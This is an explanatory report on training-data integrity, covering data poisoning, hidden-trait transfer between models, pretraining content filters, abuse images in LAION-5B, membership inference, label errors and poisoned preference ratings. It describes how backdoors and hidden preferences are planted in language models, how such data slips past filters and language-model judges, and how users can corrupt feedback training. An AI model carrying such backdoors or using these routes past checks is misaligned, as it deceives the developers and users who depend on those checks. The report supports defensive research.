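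A developer who wants to know whether anyone attacked has a harder task. At a minute per document, checking the flagged million by hand would take one person about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. Running a second detector with the same rates on those documents would leave about 245 poisoned and 1,000 clean, so about one in five would be poisoned. That assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both would probably flag the same odd but harmless text. Random spot checks, which some standards prescribe, hardly help, because a sample of 4,000 documents from the whole dataset has about a one in 1,000 chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

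The 99% is the most doubtful number in the calculation, because researchers can measure it for attacks they have built themselves but not for unknown attacks.

### Training in parts and taking a vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poison without finding it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. The classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Each item's content determines which part it goes into, so one added item can affect only one part and therefore one vote.

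If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then no k insertions or deletions can change the result as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The factor of two arises because a corrupted classifier can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. Suppose 50 classifiers vote on an email, 33 for "spam" and 17 for "not spam". The margin is 16, so no seven changes to the training data can alter the verdict. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. It ensures only that the verdict is the same as it would have been without those k changes, not that it is correct.

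Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The backdoors that Tran and colleagues studied on CIFAR-10 used 250 or more. Better voting schemes may not raise the guarantee to that level. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

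Text is harder to certify because every word a model generates affects the words after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish a guarantee that the output stays exactly the same from a guarantee that an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output. The second is often more useful, and they obtained it for AI agents' tool calls against attackers who change up to 0.5% of the dataset. Against practical backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

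The method adds extra computation mainly when people use the system, since every model in the ensemble has to run for every word. Ghitu and Wicker apply it to fine-tuning. Using it in pre-training would mean training dozens of large models, each on a small fraction of the data, and would probably produce a weaker system.

### Traits that no reader can see

Some data changes a model without containing anything a judge could flag. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in 2026, described this effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student may then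 name the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

For the effect to occur, the student has to start from the same base model as the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that helps to explain this: a small enough training step on any text the teacher writes moves such a student's parameters towards the teacher's. When researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. The risk is therefore greatest for a developer who uses one model to write training data for another built on the same base model.

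Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model that named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training did so up to 50.4% of the time afterwards, but only about 13% once the researchers removed its usual opening instructions. Egan and colleagues call the effect general because they saw it in all ten of their tasks, including code and news summaries. But they used one model and one size of LoRA add-on, so their results do not show whether the effect occurs with other sizes or when the whole model is fine-tuned.

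A student model can also pick up a hidden trait without training on any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers, which are scored by a judge model with a hidden preference. The student picks up the preference through the scores, though the researchers detected no transfer when the judge was a different model.

The attack in *Phantom Transfer* works without a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model give brief answers to 52,000 ordinary requests while secretly favouring a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns, or in which a judge found any trace of the preference in three readings. The remaining answers were ones like "59°" for a temperature conversion, yet models from other families trained on them still picked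 up the preference.

The researchers tried eleven defences, including a control that removed 10% of the items at random. The word-frequency filters and language-model judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned items, about the same share as they flag in clean data. The table gives the share of test questions on which GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training. "Informed" defences were built with knowledge of the attack.

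| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Informed language-model judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Informed classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are designed to find a poisoned minority among clean items, but every item in these datasets came from the biased teacher, so their failure is not very surprising. The judge's failure is more worrying because the judge had a full description of the attack.

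This is also a very different threat from 250 poisoned documents in a web crawl. The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned items, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. An attacker would need to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, as a contractor or the publisher of a popular public dataset might. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

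### Paraphrasing, testing the model and combining checks

Having another model rewrite every answer, which is meant to destroy hidden patterns, can weaken this attack but doesn't reliably stop it. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which seems too harsh for GPT-4.1 mini, where the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. For the larger GPT-4.1, it fell only from 80% to 60%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rate for the UK rose.

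Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict a dataset's effect before training. They average the base model's activations over the dataset, then add that average to the model's activations as it answers test questions and measure how the answers change. For a dataset that raised a model's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 30.0%, the method predicted 25.8%, while keyword filters and a language-model judge detected nothing. It was less accurate for other preferences. It predicted 22.0% for Reagan, when the real figure was 98.4%, and a rise for New York, when training produced a steep fall. The researchers also chose the strength of the added signal by its results, which a developer could not do without already knowing the effect of training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports no useful sign of the trait in activations or gradients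 when the teacher model's preference came from a prompt.

Testing the finished model is more promising for simple cases. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged them as suspicious every time, but also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. Direct questions worked much less well on a version they built in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over many steps, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

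Two newer methods let testers look for hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes training a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on harmless text. The imitation does not learn what the suspect model does after a trigger, so the two models diverge on prompts that contain the trigger or something close in meaning, though a tester still has to try such a prompt.

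Egan and colleagues fine-tuned one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher model, which had a hidden trait, a favourite animal. The tasks changed the parameters in different ways, but the trait changed them in much the same way each time. The trait's direction is roughly S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average parameter change and S is a matrix of how the changes vary between datasets. When the researchers greatly amplified that direction, the model revealed the trait by mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting the direction removed the preference with little effect on the tasks. The researchers have not tested the method on backdoors.

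Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should combine records of where data came from, checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use such records to train a separate model on each supplier's data, then generate new training answers from what the models agree on. Under their stricter rule, a word becomes more likely than in the base model only if every supplier's model makes it more likely, so one clean supplier can block a change that all the others support. In a test where three of four models had learned bad medical advice, the final model gave such advice in at most 5% of its answers. It also kept the useful skill that all four had learned, sorting users' requests by purpose. But the four datasets were artificial variations on the same material, so the test does not show that real suppliers differ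 enough for this to work. The method also fails if one attacker poses as several suppliers, which a developer can rule out only by checking suppliers' identities.

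## What content and privacy filters miss, damage or reveal

Content and privacy filters have to classify billions of items quickly, and the same words can be harmful on one page and harmless on another. This makes filtering difficult even though most abuse, pornography and personal information on the web is in plain view, unlike planted data, which someone has disguised.

### How filters decide

A keyword filter removes any page that contains a forbidden term, or more than a set number of them. The filter for C4, a widely used collection of web text, uses a list of sexual vocabulary and removes a page after a single match, so it removes sex education along with pornography.

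Quality scores cannot replace toxicity scores, since the quality filters in the benchmark from *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) left most of the toxic content in place. *What Are They Filtering Out?* trained a quality classifier on 50,000 documents that counted as high-quality and 50,000 random ones from Common Crawl. Toxicity classifiers are trained on abusive text. HateBERT, for example, was trained on text from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse.

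Personal-data detectors usually combine fixed patterns, which find email addresses and card numbers, with a model that recognises names from the surrounding words. The patterns miss a phone number written in words. The model may detect a name but not whether it belongs to a novelist or a patient.

Any scoring filter requires the developer to choose a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually exact figures for the errors that result from this choice. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to remove biology texts on topics related to biological weapons. A language model picked 6,178 technical terms out of research papers on these topics, and the filter flags any document with at least two of them. In a test on labelled documents, the filter caught 98% of the texts on the target topics, but only 44%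 of the documents it flagged were about those topics.

The team therefore trained a classifier to recheck the flagged documents. It splits each document into chunks, estimates how likely each chunk is to be about a target topic, and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Long documents have more chunks, so they are more likely to be rejected. The table shows the effect on the data for the last stage of pre-training.

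| Filter | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 9.36% |
| List, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% |
| List, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% |

At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier rejects even documents it scores as roughly 1% likely to be about the target topics. Raising the threshold to 0.5 keeps more than half of the rejected documents, some of which will be about those topics.

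### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Many of its questions contain clues to the answer, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped 405 items that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a version that scores each possible answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

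| Test | No filter | Keyword list throughout | Keyword list, with classifier in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Without the options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. General ability fell by at most half a point. The apparent gain in the last column comes mostly from one reading test, so it may be due to chance. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

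The bigger benefit is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safety methods applied after pre-training tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can bring it back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject.

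O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that an attacker who can run 100 can probably run more. They think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, and a web search tool could supply the same text. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

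Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to push into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with any request, from almost any text. This explanation fits the evidence so far, but they did not test it directly.

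Anthropic has tried similar filtering for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines missed items and false positives into one number, and 1 is perfect). It was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

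Language models had written the test documents, and the ranking did not hold up on real ones. When Sonnet rechecked the small model's choices, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier alone worked. It cut accuracy on those questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

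General abilities did not drop significantly. But even the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

Both projects discard whole documents, including the harmless parts. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This gave a better trade-off than filtering whole documents between removing the subject and keeping related knowledge.

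### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images, with captions, that the German non-profit LAION assembled in 2022. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. LAION had tried to filter out illegal content, but *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among the linked images.

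Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, focused on links that LAION's safety classifier had marked as unsafe, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. He checked them with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and searched for pictures similar to the matches. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts validated 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset.

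In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. LAION had compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and removed 2,236 matches without opening any of them. It could do this because it already had a hash of every image, computed in 2023 to guard against the image-swapping attack that Carlini and colleagues described.

LAION's classifier had correctly given most of the matches an "unsafe" score above 0.95, but LAION used the scores as labels and left the images in the dataset.

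LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead. The Stanford researchers called their own figure "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). LAION's limit covers only images that child-protection organisations already knew about, and the hashes it used match only exact copies. Thiel's other methods also found new images, which outside experts later verified, so the true number could well be higher.

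Anyone could list the removed links by comparing the old dataset with the new one, and offenders could use that list as a directory. To hide the 2,236 links, LAION also removed about 65 million others that had scores above 0.95 and suspicious keywords. A stricter version of the dataset lowers the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most pornography, and loses 176 million links.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Thiel praised the new version but called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of Stable Diffusion remained easily accessible until around the time the dataset was re-released.

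Some child-safety organisations recommend a broader filter that removes all images of children from datasets that also contain adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 automatic detectors. The best found 94% of the images of children, which would still leave millions of them in a dataset of billions of images. They conclude that such filtering gives limited protection for models that stay on a developer's servers and none for open-weight models. The filtering also makes models worse at depicting harmless related subjects, such as playgrounds.

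### Whose writing disappears

Filters remove some people's writing at higher rates than others'. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training collections for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. C4 exists both with and without its keyword filter, so comparing their counts for the two versions shows the filter's effect.

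| Documents in C4 | Without the keyword filter | With it | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Classified as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The classifier behind the second row is unreliable. Three native speakers checked a sample, and even in the best group they found features of the language in only 44.7% of the texts. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so the 37% includes documents that few people would want to keep. But the filter also changed the language of what remained. Sentences without "is" or "are", such as "he at home", were the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 other filters, most of which were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans.

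*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's keyword list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates would be much lower for web text in general, most of which no filter flags. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%), because it has no terms for transgender people.

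Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many disputed sentences, so the usual error rate is probably lower. The filters also let private information through. When Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, checked sentences that had passed all four filters, about a third of its warnings concerned privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect.

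### Writing for the filter

People who know how a filter scores text can write text that scores well, much as website owners do for search engines. The quality classifier in *Olmo 3* gives higher scores to text that resembles helpful answers, so a false claim in a neat question-and-answer format might score better than a true one in a rambling forum post.

Some attacks already produce poisoned text that is more predictable than genuine text. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes planted captions for models that learn to match pictures with text. These captions had an average perplexity of 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, so a filter that selects for predictability would tend to favour the poisoned captions.

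*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) exploited a selection method that scores images and ignores their captions. An attacker can choose an image that is likely to be selected and attach any caption to it. Five such items left a measurable trace in a model, whether the training set was small or held a million items. Neither experiment attacked a text-quality classifier, so how easily someone could fool one at the scale of pre-training is still unknown.

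### Working out who was in the data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a dataset. The attacker already has the record and looks for signs that it influenced a result derived from the dataset. Membership can itself be sensitive, since a scan from a cancer clinic's dataset probably belongs to a patient of the clinic.

LiRA, a widely used attack, trains many models, half of them with the record and half without. It then asks which group the real model resembles more:

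v = log p(observation | record in) − log p(observation | record out)

A higher v is stronger evidence that the record was in the data. Researchers often report the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly labels only 1% of non-members as members. Random guessing would find 1% of members at that error rate.

Unusual records are the easiest to detect, so a developer might delete them before training. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that deleting them exposes other records that had been safe. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, explains that a model memorises other records more to compensate for a missing one. Suppose a dataset includes records of two patients with the same rare disease. If one patient has their record deleted, the other patient's record becomes the model's only example of the disease and may be easier to detect.

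### When the selection gives away private data

Some developers avoid training on private data. A hospital with a few hundred scans, for example, could use them to pick similar images from a public collection, then train only on the public images. Wahdany and colleagues showed that the selection itself can reveal which scans the hospital used.

In one of the two selection methods they attacked, the score of a public image x is its similarity to the closest private image:

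s(x) = max_j cos(φ(x), φ(t_j))

Here φ turns an image into a list of numbers, cos measures how similar two lists are, and t_j is the jth private image. Each score therefore comes from a single private image. Someone who has a candidate image can calculate its similarity to x. If the similarity equals the published score, the candidate was probably in the private set. If it is higher, the candidate cannot have been in the set, because the published score would have been at least that high.

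In a test with 1,000 private images, attacks on the scores found 98.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even without the scores, the list of selected public images was enough to identify every private image that was the closest match for a public one. Many images went undetected because they had no influence. In one medical dataset, 98% were not the closest match for any public image.

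The final model leaked less. To learn anything from it, the attackers had to plant images in the public collection that the method would select only if a certain private image was present. They then identified up to 21.4% of the images in the private set. Training a model for every test would have taken too much computation, so they usually checked only whether the method had selected the planted images.

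The other method, TRAK, averages over all the private images, which hides individual images well in a large set but much less well in a small one. In the 1,000-image test, the attack found every member. Hospitals and banks might want to use public images because their own datasets are often small.

Removing the most exposed images did not stop the leaks from the first method, because the onion effect appeared there too. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single record can change the result much. With enough noise, the attacks found only 1.1% of members for the first method and 1.7% for TRAK, which is close to guessing. Wahdany and colleagues have not yet worked out in detail how much this noise reduces the quality of the selection.

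### Missing names and stored rejects

De-identification removes names and other direct identifiers, but the remaining details can still point to one person. Suppose a medical note gives a patient's sex, date of birth and home town of 20,000 people. With ages spread evenly over 80 years, there are 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date. The chance that nobody else in town shares the patient's combination is about

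(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 0.71

Real ages are less evenly distributed, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but anyone with a list of residents' birth dates could still match most such notes to a name. A detector that reads one document at a time cannot take such a list into account. Masking names, as *MoganBert-TR* did, does not remove this risk. Discarding the whole document, as *Olmo 3* does with sensitive PDFs, removes it but loses more data.

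A good filter gathers the worst documents in one place, and developers must then decide what to do with them. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Developers also deliberately collect harmful material to train filters. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. It contained nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be child abuse material or other harmful images of minors. The set had been available for download since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

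Deleting rejected material promptly limits this danger, and China's standard for pre-training and fine-tuning data has a rule on deleting intermediate files. But deletion also makes a filter's mistakes harder to find. Researchers can measure the effect of C4's keyword list on African American Language only because an unfiltered version still exists. Keeping only hashes of the rejected files would not help, because nobody can tell from a hash whether the filter was right to reject the original.

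## Labelling errors, dishonest labels and the rules for annotators

A wrong label can come from an annotator who made an honest mistake, a careless or hostile annotator, or a language model doing the annotator's job. It is rarely possible to tell which from the finished dataset. For example, a preference score of 2 that should have been −2 looks the same whether the annotator was tired or bribed.

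### Honest mistakes

Label errors are common even in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or each item in a sample if too many were flagged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

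| Dataset | Items | Flagged items checked | Confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10 million | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
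| QuickDraw (quick sketches) | 50 million | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

These are minimum figures because nobody checked the items that the program did not flag. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the same ImageNet images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier estimate. They also revised the class definitions, which may explain part of the difference. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, so any single label for them is incomplete.

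Specialised material can have much higher error rates. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items checked in each of two datasets that pair English sentences with formal logic. Language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers. Most of these figures come from test data. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) points out that developers usually check training data less carefully, so its error rate may be higher.

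### Confident learning

The program that flagged the labels uses confident learning, a method set out by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It compares each given label with a model's predicted probabilities:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part and have it predict the labels of the part left out, so that it never judges a label it has learned from.
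2. For each class j, average the probability that the model gives to j over all n_j items labelled j. This average is the threshold, t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p_j(x).
3. Count an item as a probable j if its own probability for j is at least t_j. If it passes several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability.
4. Flag the item if that class differs from its label.

Suppose annotators have marked six comments as safe or harmful.

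| Comment | Given label | Probability safe | Probability harmful | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.95 | 0.05 | safe |
| B | safe | 0.85 | 0.15 | safe |
| C | safe | 0.30 | 0.70 | harmful (flagged) |
| D | harmful | 0.20 | 0.80 | harmful |
| E | harmful | 0.40 | 0.60 | harmful |
| F | harmful | 0.65 | 0.35 | neither |

The threshold for "safe" is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.70, and for "harmful" it is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.35) / 3 ≈ 0.58. Comment C passes the threshold for "harmful", so the method flags it. For comment F, the model also gives the other label a higher probability, but 0.65 is below the 0.70 threshold for "safe", so the method does not flag F. Separate thresholds matter when a model is consistently more confident about one class than another.

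When Northcutt and colleagues deliberately changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the standard version of confident learning found 86–88% of the wrong ones, and 67–70% of the items it flagged were wrong. Real errors are usually rarer, which makes false positives more common. Across the ten datasets in the 2021 study, crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as errors, and only 54 of 275 for CIFAR-10. The false positives include unusual but correct items, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. In the Amazon data, a simple word-based model mistook sarcastic one-star reviews for praise. A developer who deletes everything flagged therefore loses some of the most unusual examples. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning flags in CIFAR-10 poorly match those that people recognise.

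The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. For example, a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard has the same chance of each error. A backdoor breaks this assumption, because the attacker mislabels only the items that contain the trigger. Splitting the data doesn't help much, because the model can learn the trigger from poisoned items in the other parts and then confidently predict the false label.

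### Agreement checks and hidden test items

A developer can ask several people to label each item and keep the majority's answer. If three annotators each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of them. But mistakes are often related. ImageNet has a photo of a snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper. It is a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical to a non-expert, and Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More non-experts would probably have repeated the mistake. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label beat the average of ten crowd workers' on such fine distinctions.

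Sometimes an item doesn't contain enough information to determine the correct label. Pang Wenbo, who teaches AI at a vocational university in Beijing, gives an example in China Youth Daily's *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (2026). A bright spot in an inflamed area on a CT scan may be a tumour or more inflammation, and only a pathology test can show which it is. Annotators who see only the scan can all agree on the wrong label.

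Hidden test items catch carelessness better. The developer mixes in questions with known answers and checks each annotator's answers to them. An annotator who answers 20 yes-or-no test items at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right.

A hostile annotator can pass that test by answering honestly except when a trigger appears. Honest colleagues can still outvote a lone attacker, but colluding annotators defeat both checks. Two colluders in a group of three can decide the majority. NVIDIA's rule keeps the three closest scores out of five, so three colluders who give the same score would get the honest scores thrown out as outliers. A company that rates its annotators by how often they agree with others would then mark down the honest ones. Colluders can also compare the questions they receive to work out which are tests, since the same test questions tend to come up for many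 people.

Assigning items at random limits the damage that colluding annotators can do. If 5% of annotators collude and the developer picks three at random for each item, colluders have a majority on about 0.7% of the items (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). That protection disappears if annotators can choose their own tasks, or if the contractor that assigns the tasks is also colluding.

### Poisoned preference ratings

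Poisoning even 0.7% of the training data could be enough to corrupt a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during fine-tuning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this attack in a public dataset from Anthropic in which a single annotator wrote each prompt and judged the answers, so nobody could outvote the attacker. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model still preferred the less harmful answer.

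| Share of ratings poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 conversations) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The middle column hardly changes, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. The last column levels off at around 27% because the model disagrees with the human ratings on about 26% of pairs even without the trigger, so reversing every judgement would give a score of 26%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) later tested the 10% model and reports that the model reversed 92.5% of the 1,580 preferences it had first got right.

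Corrupting the finished chatbot took about ten times as much poison. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the ratings, some 2,100 conversations, and the chatbot's size made no difference. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can neither choose nor directly rate the answers the chatbot produces in the last stage of training. They also suggest that a method built to cope with annotators who often disagree may tolerate some false ratings. A share of 3% was enough when the attack covered a single topic, or when the last stage ran twice. Even with two runs, 3% worked less well than 5% did with one. This is only one comparison, but it hints that the share of poisoned items matters more than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments.

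The 5% figure also depends on favourable conditions for the attacker. Nobody checked the ratings, and both stages of training used the same prompts.

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. This removes a step that seemed to give some protection. *SAFER* (2025) cites one DPO experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of pairs planted a backdoor, and another attack that needed to flip only 0.3% of preference labels, chosen for their effect. But in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models received light DPO training, one pass with a small add-on to the model, on data in which 10% of pairs were poisoned. They learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but only sometimes gave such answers to new prompts. The percentage an attacker needs to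 poison therefore depends on which pairs they change and what they want the model to do.

The planted behaviour can look harmless. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that makes a chatbot give unusually long answers after a trigger. A reviewer who sees an annotator choose the longer of two decent answers has little reason to object.

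Random mistakes do much less damage than deliberately chosen ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped preference labels at random and measured the gap between a reward model's scores for better and worse answers. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about quality, but longer answers still tended to score higher. So careless annotators can also push a chatbot towards long answers.

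Developers can make preference training less sensitive to false ratings. The method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) works without a clean sample or any knowledge of the attack, but it needs an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, which a developer who buys data can only guess. *PoisonBench* (2024) notes that model owners usually lack a full record of where their preference data came from and how people or models produced it.

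Some attackers can tamper with training feedback without becoming annotators. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user can change a chatbot for everyone if its developer trains it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The user gets the chatbot to produce a false statement some of the time, then upvotes that statement when it appears. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code.

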